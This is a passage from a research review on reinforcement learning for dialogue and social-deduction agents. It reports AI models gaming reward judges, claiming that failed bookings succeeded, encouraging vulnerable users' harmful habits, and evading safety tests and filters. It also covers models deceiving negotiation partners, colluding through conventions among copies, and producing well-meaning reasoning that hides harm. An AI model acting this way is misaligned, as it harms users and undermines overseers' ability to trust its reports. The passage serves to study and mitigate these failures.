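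**Several judges** are, in principle, harder to fool than one. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes groups of reward models as a common remedy, alongside randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for testing, as *Sotopia-RL* did with its five judges. Training a conversational agent against a panel would be a natural next experiment, though *Sotopia-RL*'s results suggest that the judges could all make the same mistake.

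**Length control** works better in tests than in training. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a way to compare two models using a judge's win rate with the estimated effect of length subtracted. This adjusted win rate is harder to inflate by padding replies and agrees better with rankings based on human votes. Applying it to the *Sotopia-RL* agents would show how much of their lead comes from writing twice as many words. In training, adding a length term to the reward blocks only one way of exploiting the judge, and a fixed penalty would be wrong for a judge that already prefers short replies.

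**Human ratings** revealed the failure in Gandhi and colleagues' study with only 200 comparisons per model because the effect was very large. Smaller effects need larger samples, as the *Sotopia-RL* ratings show. People also rate too slowly to supply the reward during training, so their ratings mostly catch hacking after it has happened.

**Removing the judge** from training gave the best dialogue results. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded each reasoning trace for how much it raised the probability of the line a person had written, so there was no judge to exploit. People chose the model's lines almost as often as the real ones, although its lead over plain imitation was only five comparisons in 200. The method needs recorded human conversations and teaches the model to reply as people typically do, which may not be the best way to reach a goal.

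**Checkable outcomes** leave less to a judge's opinion. Kang and colleagues found that more than a third of the conversations a judge had rated highly failed their outcome checks, though training mainly on outcomes brought only a modest gain. An agent can't flatter a program that compares results, but it can still raise its score by lying to its partner.

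## Deception and manipulation of conversation partners

An agent that fools its judge gets a score it hasn't earned, but an agent can mislead its conversation partner and still be scored accurately. For example, a seller who invents a rival offer may get a higher price for a bicycle, and a score based on that price doesn't account for the buyer's interests. The two problems overlap when the partner also supplies the reward, as the simulated users in *RLVER* do, because the agent can then raise its score by changing what the user believes or wants.

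### How the studies measure deception

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive, and nobody can observe a language model's intentions directly. Researchers therefore measure what the agent writes or what its partner ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compared five measures of deception on conversations between two models, such as a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house. Three use a judge to assess each of the seller's lines for falsehood or deceptiveness, and the other two use a model to estimate the buyer's beliefs as the conversation goes on.

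The team's own measure, belief misalignment, captures how much further from the truth the buyer has moved:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of lines the seller spoke. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is spacious and 0.5 that it has a garage, for a total distance of 1 from the truth. The seller calls the house spacious and answers a question about the garage by praising the street, which moves the beliefs to 0.9 and 0.6. The distance is now 1.5, so $M$ is $(1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$. The evasion raises $M$ even though the seller never mentioned a garage, while a lie that the buyer didn't believe would not.

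Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the other measures. The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes them hard to interpret on their own, so comparing models is safer. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means that the listener's beliefs were as accurate after the conversation as before it. The average score of 0.41 for models with no instruction to deceive would then mean that listeners ended up slightly better informed.

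Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had GPT-5.2 rate the honesty of bargaining agents from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the partner against the agent's own interest. An agent that withholds information without lying gets 2. They use words such as "lying" as metaphors and don't attribute real intentions to the models.

Manipulation is broader than deception, since an agent can manipulate somebody by encouraging what they already want to do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for getting good ratings from users in ways that don't serve them.

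### Training on users' ratings

Williams and colleagues gave an early and careful demonstration of feedback gaming. They studied what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful. They started from the already safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
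|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | To leave out the risks |
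| Political questions | Hints at a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses labeled good or bad, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

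Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more cards. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid notice. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when they heard that a booking had failed, so the model learned to hide the failure.

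The team designed the settings to make these results possible. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting the users who take the harmful action have a good experience. Each conversation has only one or two turns, because training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not increase harm. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users. The same behavior appeared in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to one small model.

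### When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable

Most people who ask a therapist about gambling would not reward encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into vulnerable users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

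Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved well with everyone else. This maximizes the reward because each group gets the replies it rates highly. The selection step may also have increased the vulnerable users' influence. If the team pooled all users when choosing the top sixteenth of conversations, the vulnerable 2 percent could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples.

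The model could single out vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up where half of the users were vulnerable, the two groups' profiles differed only in favorite color, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, the opening situations were identical, and the model had to find out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 percent of the others.

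### Why filters and standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, reduced the harm only a little, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training set.

The second mitigation was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes and learned to discourage users from booking at all, with lines such as "are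 you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" That behavior is harder to catch because a sensible assistant might occasionally ask the same question.

The team then ran two standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Scores often didn't change after training, even when every user in training had been vulnerable. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior, so the model answers them as it would answer an ordinary user. The safety data made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores of models that remained harmful in therapy conversations. A judge can recognize the overt cases if it reads conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has those.

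Williams and colleagues also let one trained model reason privately before replying, which it had never done in training. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning. A developer who read only the reasoning traces might conclude that the model meant well.

### Competing for an audience

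In the therapy setting, the person who gives the rating is also the person harmed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win over a whole audience. Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion parameters each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of these people preferred, the same kind of filtering as in *SOTOPIA-π*. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

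GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second version of training.

| Harm | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
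| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In the paper's best-known result, disinformation from the Qwen model rose 188.6 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. That is about 32 more posts out of 1,024, a clear effect. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing is much less certain because it amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, and the rate for the untrained Llama model varied by more than that between repeated runs of the check. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell.

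The abstract also pairs results from different runs. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales with the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, but the gain comes from the first version of training, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographics such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation rose again. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The finding that competition makes models less truthful therefore holds only for some harms and audiences. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gain wasn't limited to simulated buyers, but they couldn't check the claims. In one example, the trained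 model described a watch case as silicone, although the original product description doesn't mention the material.

### Persuading real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion in almost 77,000 British adults, who discussed political issues with a language model and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. The language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selects for the same thing that reinforcement learning would, but without changing the language model itself.

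The table shows the effect of several changes on persuasion and on the share of checkable claims that were accurate, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
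| Telling a Llama model to make up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The first and last rows suggest that false claims were a side effect of persuasion and not its cause. (The persuasion effects in the second and last rows were not statistically significant.) The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and figures, and models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. Replies chosen by the reward model contained about one more claim per conversation. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. A reward for persuasion could therefore lower accuracy without rewarding false claims themselves, because it rewards making more claims and ignores whether they are true.

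### Separating training from prompting

A prompt can reduce honesty as much as training can. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent, a much larger drop than the reward model caused in the Llama models. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge rated about 26 percent of lines deceptive even when nothing in the prompt asked for deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that bid against each other, reports deception rates above 84 percent by default. Explicit permission to deceive made the agents' bids more deceptive but didn't help them win.

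Prompting models to be honest is also unreliable. On the house task, telling Gemma-2-27B to be truthful lowered its belief misalignment from 0.48 to 0.33, but the same instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.67 to 0.75. A claim that training makes an agent deceptive therefore needs a comparison with the untrained model under the same prompt.

### Bargaining for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues made that comparison. In their games, a buyer and a seller haggle over everyday goods such as a bag of rice, and each has a private price limit. In every round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The agent's reward is its share of the gap between the limits, or zero if there is no deal. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with CISPO, a related algorithm.

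All five untrained models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew the partner's limit and the partner didn't know theirs. Their dishonesty did not help them, and the uninformed side usually got the better price, apparently because it opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side made concessions.

Training the buyer lowered the price by 45 percent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and lowered the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35 percent of the gap under GRPO and 47 percent under CISPO, and lowered the seller's honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. Under CISPO, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

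These results show that training for profit harmed the partner, but they are weaker evidence that it taught the agent to lie. The team observed that the trained agents' messages stayed as bland as before while their offers became more aggressive, so much of the gain probably came from tougher bidding. The honesty ratings also come from a single judge model. In self-play, the seller again became less honest, and the two sides' combined earnings fell by up to 14 percent of the gap. The buyer became slightly more trusting, although training against a dishonest seller might be expected to make it less so.

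*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on economic outcomes. The agent progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion, which need not be dishonest, and captured more than twice the share of the available gain that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4.

### Why a goal reward can favor lying

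A simple calculation shows when lying pays. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price for a bag of rice is $1.50 and the buyer would pay up to $2.50. The seller names a lowest price, and they trade halfway between that and $2.50. An honest seller gets $2.00, which is half of the one-dollar gap, for a reward of 0.5. A seller who claims a lowest price of $2.10 gets $2.30, for a reward of 0.8. If the buyer sees through the lie with probability $q$ and walks away, lying is still better on average whenever

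$$(1 - q) \cdot 0.8 > 0.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 0.375$$

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that uninformed agents were mildly credulous, so a low value of $q$ is plausible. Training can also produce deception just by reinforcing the misleading claims that untrained models already make.

The next table shows how penalties and repeated meetings change the average reward if the buyer catches 10 percent of lies. In the last row, each sale has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, and a buyer who catches a lie never returns.

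| Situation | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| One sale | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| One sale, judge catches half of lies, penalty 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| One sale, judge catches half of lies, penalty 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Repeated sales | 5.00 | 3.79 |

If a judge misses half of the lies, the penalty must exceed 0.44, almost as much as the honest seller's reward, to make honesty the better choice. A smaller penalty lowers the liar's reward, but lying remains the better choice. Repeated meetings make honesty the better choice without a judge, as long as the chance of another sale is above about 81 percent.

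Few of the training experiments include anything like what the last row describes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents have no memory of earlier bargains, and a SOTOPIA conversation ends before anyone can discover a broken promise. A relationship score, such as SOTOPIA's, discourages a lie only if the judge recognizes it or the partner reacts to it during the conversation.

### Penalties for deception

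Abdulhai and colleagues tested a penalty on the house task by training Llama-3.1-8B on whole conversations to minimize belief misalignment. The table shows how well each version did at the task and how much it misled the buyer.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
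| PPO, less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The team reports that PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6 percent relative to the instruction-tuned version of the model (0.49), without a significant loss of performance. But the task reward fell by almost a quarter. Part of that drop could be noise, since scores vary widely between conversations, though all the KTO versions lost about as much.

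Training on the task reward alone barely changed deception, but it also lowered the task reward from 0.52 to 0.40. Since the agent didn't learn to pursue the goal better, the experiment doesn't test the argument that goal rewards favor lying. The filtered fine-tuning is more interesting for anyone who wants a useful agent, because it cut misalignment by 40 percent without hurting task performance.

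The penalty has its own weaknesses. The study used the same measure for training and testing, so the agent may have learned what satisfies a simulated listener. Nobody tested the agent on human buyers. The measure also requires a list of the true facts about the house, which a simulator has but an online marketplace usually lacks.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) addresses this problem through the marketplace, whose operator can attach reputation penalties to agents without retraining them. Reputation would bring real trading closer to the repeated-sales row of the table. Repeated interaction could still cause harm, because agents that are honest with each other can still take advantage of a third party. The paper cites earlier work in which language-model agents that met repeatedly in an auction learned to collude.

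## Learning hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us

Lying is allowed and expected in hidden-role games, whereas most buyers assume that a seller won't invent a rival offer. The game program stores every player's side, so it can determine who won and whose suspicions were right without a judge.

### The rules

In a common seven-player version of Werewolf, also known as Mafia, two players are Werewolves and the other five form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. Each night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves chose. Each day, the survivors hear who died, speak once each and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role. The village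 wins when it has voted out both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

In Avalon, every player stays in the game until the end. Players propose teams for missions and everyone votes on each team. Good players need the missions to succeed, while hidden Evil players try to join the teams and sabotage the missions. One Good player, Merlin, knows who is Evil but has to hide this knowledge. If the missions succeed, an Evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for Evil by identifying Merlin.

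In Among Us, crewmates walk between rooms on a map and complete tasks while an imposter kills them one at a time. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss and vote to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting the imposter. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this game because players have evidence. A crewmate may have seen another player leave the room where the body was, whereas players can't check most claims in Werewolf.

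### What makes the games useful for training

*MINDGAMES* (2026) argues that questions about fixed stories can't capture how agents reason about others who respond in real time. It presents a contest of games, including Mafia, that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. Players in these games have to work out what others know, and a remark matters only if it changes what someone does next.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the discussion. Suppose that the village in the seven-player game votes at random and the Doctor never saves anyone. After the first night, two Werewolves and four others remain. The village has to hit a Werewolf at once, since losing one more player by day and another by night leaves two against two. The second vote then has to find one Werewolf among four players, and another miss loses the game. The village wins with probability

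$$\frac{2}{6} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8\%$$

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of removing the discussion in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*. Their best agents won 30 percent of games as the village with discussion and 6 percent without it, which is about what random voting would achieve.

### A learned policy that picks from a language model's proposals

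That 2023 agent was built without training a language model. Xu and colleagues had noticed that language models could reason correctly about a game and still play it badly. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 always concluded that it should choose at random, and then chose Rock too often. Opponents can exploit this kind of habit in Werewolf. A prompted agent tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor could beat it by always protecting Player 0.

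Their agent makes each decision in three steps. A language model sorts what has happened into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses every player's role. It then proposes three strategically different actions, for example three things a Werewolf could say about a suspected Seer. Finally, a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one.

The network earned 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat, with smaller rewards during the game, such as 1 point for voting for a Werewolf and 2 for finding one as the Seer. The printed list also subtracts 5 points from the village for voting out a Werewolf, presumably a misprint for a gain. In each training game, the learning agent played four of the seven seats, and agents drawn from a pool played the other three. The pool began with six prompted characters, including a "quiet follower" and an "aggressive accuser",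 and grew to include earlier versions of the network.

Training removed the habits. The agent spread its first-night kills almost evenly, and as the Doctor it protected itself 94 percent of the time, which is the best policy when nobody has any information yet. It had the highest win rate on both sides against four other language-model agents. The team then recruited 160 people and compared a person, the trained agent and a prompted agent in the same seat. The table shows the percentage of games each won.

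| Occupant of the seat | Other six seats: copies of the agent | Other six seats: people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 42 | 42 |
| Trained agent | 50 | 52 |
| Person | 48 | 52 |

The trained agent matched average human players, although the figures have errors of 3 to 8 points. The trained network accounted for only part of this performance. When the language model chose among its own proposals without the network, the win rate fell from 30 to 23 percent for the village and from 70 to 61 percent for the Werewolves. Removing the role-guessing step, which used only prompting, lowered the win rate by another 6 or 7 points on each side. The network also could only choose among three proposed speeches, so it couldn't help much if all three were poor.

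### Training the language model on preferred moves

Two papers from early 2025 trained the language model itself. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, turned the open-ended conversation into a game small enough to solve. Llama-3-8B played all the roles against itself, proposing several different speeches each time. The team grouped similar speeches into a limited number of strategies, such as claiming to be the Seer, and ran a game-solving algorithm on this simplified version of Werewolf. The algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, for each strategy $a$:

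$$\text{regret}_{\text{new}}(a) = \text{regret}_{\text{old}}(a) + (U_a - U_{\text{mix}})$$

Here $U_a$ is the payoff from using strategy $a$ while everyone else plays as before, and $U_{\text{mix}}$ is the payoff from the current mix of strategies. The total grows when $a$ does better than the mix. The team then used DPO to make the model favor speeches from the better strategies, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. In the text, the speech with the lower regret is preferred, but by the formula it should be the one with the higher regret, so the text probably uses "regret" more loosely.

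The agent got stronger with each cycle, and the team reports that it beat four earlier agents when playing either side, but it trained only with versions of itself.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, tested whether that matters. They worked with a nine-player version in which three Werewolves face six others, including a Witch who can save one player and poison another. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on strategy guides and on 331 games in which 17 expert players had written down their reasoning. The models then played against a varied pool that included GPT-4o, Claude and other trained agents. Instead of crediting whole games, the team labelled single moves as good or bad:

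- Rules judged night actions and votes. Poisoning a Werewolf was good, and splitting the village's vote was bad.
- The vote judged speeches. A player whom the others voted out had probably spoken badly.
- GPT-4o checked whether speeches agreed with the events of the game.

The team then trained the models on these moves with KTO. The 72-billion-parameter model won an average of 61 percent of its games against the other models. The version trained only to imitate the experts won 55 percent, so most of the skill came from imitation.

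Tests on a 14-billion-parameter model measured the effects of the two design choices separately. Training against the pool gave an average win rate of 53 percent, compared with 48 percent for self-play against copies of the imitation model. The self-play model did well against the imitation model it had trained with and poorly against GPT-4o. (*One Model, All Roles* also used self-play to train a Werewolf agent.) Labelling every move from a won game as good and every move from a lost game as bad gave an average win rate of 46 percent, below the 50 percent of the model that had only imitated experts.

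Against experienced human players, the 72B model won 12 of 20 games. Ye and colleagues describe this as on par with high-level players, but the standard error over 20 games is about 11 percentage points. They also had the models read 51 expert games and guess which side each player was on. The imitation model was right 79.3 percent of the time, the KTO model 78.4 percent, and the experts 76.1 percent. KTO improved the votes, from 71.1 to 73.8 percent for Werewolves, but not the guesses about other players' sides, which the votes are supposed to depend on.

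### Among Us: paying for changes in belief

Sarkar and colleagues trained their agent with separate signals for understanding messages and for sending useful ones. The agent is RWKV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that processes very long texts with little compute. Four crewmates face one imposter, and after every message in a discussion, each living crewmate reports whom they would vote for at that point. These answers don't affect the game, but they record what each crewmate believes.

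For listening, the program knows the imposter $q$, so it can train each crewmate directly towards the right answer. If $\tau_t^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has seen and heard by time $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t^i)$$

This falls from 1.61 to 0.51 as the probability that the crewmate gives to the real imposter rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This part is supervised learning. For speaking, there is no correct message to copy, so the team used a reward. Let $B_t$ be the sum of those probabilities over all living crewmates $C_t$. The crewmate who has just spoken receives

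$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. In the following example, Red is the imposter, and the columns show how strongly each surviving crewmate suspects Red.

| Message | Purple | Yellow | Green | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | |
| Green: "I saw Red leave the room with the body" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
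| Red: "Green is lying" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

Green earns 0.6. When the team trained imposters, it reversed the sign, so Red would earn 0.4 for the denial. The changes always add up to the total shift over the discussion, which solves the credit-assignment problem without a judge. However, the division depends on who speaks first. If Yellow had also seen Red and repeated Green's report, Yellow's message would earn less, even though it might have worked just as well alone.

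The untrained model won less than 20 percent of its games. Plain reinforcement learning, with rewards for winning and completing tasks, did much better, but the model never learned to find the imposter. Even a model first trained to listen soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. A player who votes correctly often still loses because the others vote wrongly, so winning is a poor measure of one player's vote. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply, and the speaking reward raised it a little more, to twice that of plain reinforcement learning. The speaking reward may have added little because the model already shared its suspicions once it had learned to form sensible ones.

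Sarkar and colleagues also found a shortcut that could arise whenever several allied agents train together. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped speaking and voted out the only player who talked, the imposter. In other runs, they all waited in the first room and voted out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game against the first imposter, but they would fail as soon as an imposter or one crewmate didn't follow them. The researchers therefore kept one crewmate frozen, so that the others had to play with an agent that didn't share their habits. Crews trained this way still won 51 to 56 percent of games after several rounds against imposters that had trained to beat them.

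### Reading others and influencing the group

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of rewards. They first used GRPO with the simplest reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in six games. One player was trained and the others were fixed models. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. The team names Secret Hitler as the clearest success, but its final reward of 0.63 is barely above its average of 0.61 over the whole run, so there is little sign of learning there either.

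The win-or-loss reward did improve play in one case, when the model always played Avalon's Assassin, because the Assassin's success depends heavily on a single judgment, who Merlin is. The model's replies shrank to brief agreement during the missions, and it saved its effort for the final guess. Lu and colleagues' small models also wrote less as their scores rose, but here short replies make sense because they reveal less about an Evil player.

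The team next rewarded the two abilities separately. To train reading, it had the model name the players it suspected, and the program compared the list with the real roles. In Werewolf, the score is F1, which combines the share of named players who are Werewolves with the share of Werewolves who are named. A model that names Anna and Ben when the Werewolves are Ben and Carl scores 0.5. Training raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf, and from 0.55 to 0.78 at sorting Avalon's players into Good and Evil. All four repeat runs of the Werewolf task improved, by 0.15 to 0.36. The gains were largest late in the game, when there is more evidence. F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. A model that suspected players out of fixed habit would be unlikely to improve this way.

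The team tested influence in two ways. The first test used One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game. The model played the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wants the others to vote for somebody else. It chose a target and earned a reward when the others voted for that player. The target's share of votes rose by 28.7 percentage points for a DeepSeek model and by 2 to 12 points for four other models. Part of the gain may not reflect influence, because a Minion can also earn the reward by targeting a player whom others already suspect.

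The Avalon test controls for this better. The other players vote on a proposed team, read the model's message, and vote again, so the change in their votes measures the message's effect. After training, the group's final decision went the intended way 11 to 21 points more often for all five models, and individual votes moved in the same direction.

### Full games with the win rate left out of the reward

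For complete games, Zhang and colleagues put one model in every seat on a side and combined the rewards:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{influence}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{events}} - \lambda_4 P_{\text{format}} - \lambda_5 P_{\text{leak}}$$

$R_{\text{events}}$ rewards useful events such as exiling a Werewolf or choosing a good team. The two penalties are for unreadable output and for revealing secret information in public. The $\lambda$ values are weights. The team recorded wins but didn't reward them, so that the win rate could serve as a separate test. The table shows approximate values at the start and end of training.

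| Game | Win rate (%) | Reading score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | 25 → nearly 100 | 0.05 → 0.70 | 0.10 → above 0.60 |
| Werewolf, nine players | 10 → 95 to 100 | Rose early, then fluctuated | Rose to 0.70 |
| Avalon | Near 0 → 65 to 75 | Rose to 0.85–0.90 | Rose to nearly 1.0 |

These are by far the largest gains in any of the game studies, and they came from a reward that doesn't include winning. The win rate is still related to the reward, because the village wins Werewolf by exiling the Werewolves, and $R_{\text{events}}$ rewards exiling them.

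The team also tested the nine-player village in 100 games against each of nine different models playing the Werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 percent against Qwen3-4B. The team concludes that the skill is general and not a response to one opponent. The results are good evidence that it generalizes across opponents, although the table gives no results for the untrained village against the same nine models.

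However, every test kept the same teammates. The village's players were all copies of one model, as were Sarkar and colleagues' crews when they invented their private conventions, and those crews also won nearly every game at first. A convention among villagers would still work against a different Werewolf. It could also raise the influence score, because a copy that follows another copy's lead counts as persuaded. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained agents' accusations as repetitive and their messages as mechanically structured, which is at least compatible with such a convention. Replacing one or two villagers with a different model, as Sarkar and colleagues did with their frozen crewmate, would show how much of the win rate depends on playing with copies.

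Evaluators who didn't know which model had played rated the nine-player games from 1 to 5. The average overall score rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and the score for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited human participants, but they also repeated the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the Werewolves, because of its overlap with "the scalable evaluator". A language model therefore probably supplied many of the ratings, perhaps 74 of the 89 for each version, since that part of the evaluation had 74 matched games.

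### Comparing the rewards

| Reward | How often it arrives | Who earns it | Does it require truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | Once per game | The whole side | No |
| Labels for single moves (Ye and colleagues) | Every move | The player who moved | In part, through the check on game events |
| Accuracy of one's own beliefs (Sarkar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues) | Several times per game | Each player | Yes |
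| Change in others' belief about the real imposter (Sarkar and colleagues) | Every message | The speaker | The conclusion must be true, the evidence needn't be |
| Votes that follow the speaker (Zhang and colleagues) | Every vote | The speaker | Only if the target has to be a real Werewolf |

**Sparsity** is the obvious problem with a win-or-loss reward. In the random-voting example, the village must vote out a Werewolf on the first day to stay in the game, and even then it loses three times in four. A win-or-loss reward would therefore give no reward for three quarters of the correct first votes.

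Shared credit makes this worse. If the Seer persuades three players, a fourth votes for an innocent Villager, and the village wins, all five earn the same reward. Ye and colleagues found that training on whole games left the model worse than imitation did, as one would expect when good and bad moves get the same label.

**Unequal sides** distort the reward in a way that is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues' Werewolves won 70 percent of their games and their villages 30 percent. Suppose a GRPO group contains as many Werewolf games as village games. The average reward is then 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, and the average advantage is

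$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5}{0.5} = +0.4 \text{ for Werewolves}, \qquad \frac{0.3 - 0.5}{0.5} = -0.4 \text{ for the village}$$

Unless each role's results are compared only with other results for that role, training would reinforce ordinary Werewolf play and discourage ordinary village play, regardless of quality. A reward for accurate beliefs about who is on which side teaches werewolves and impostors nothing, because they already know. They need a reward based on what other players come to believe.

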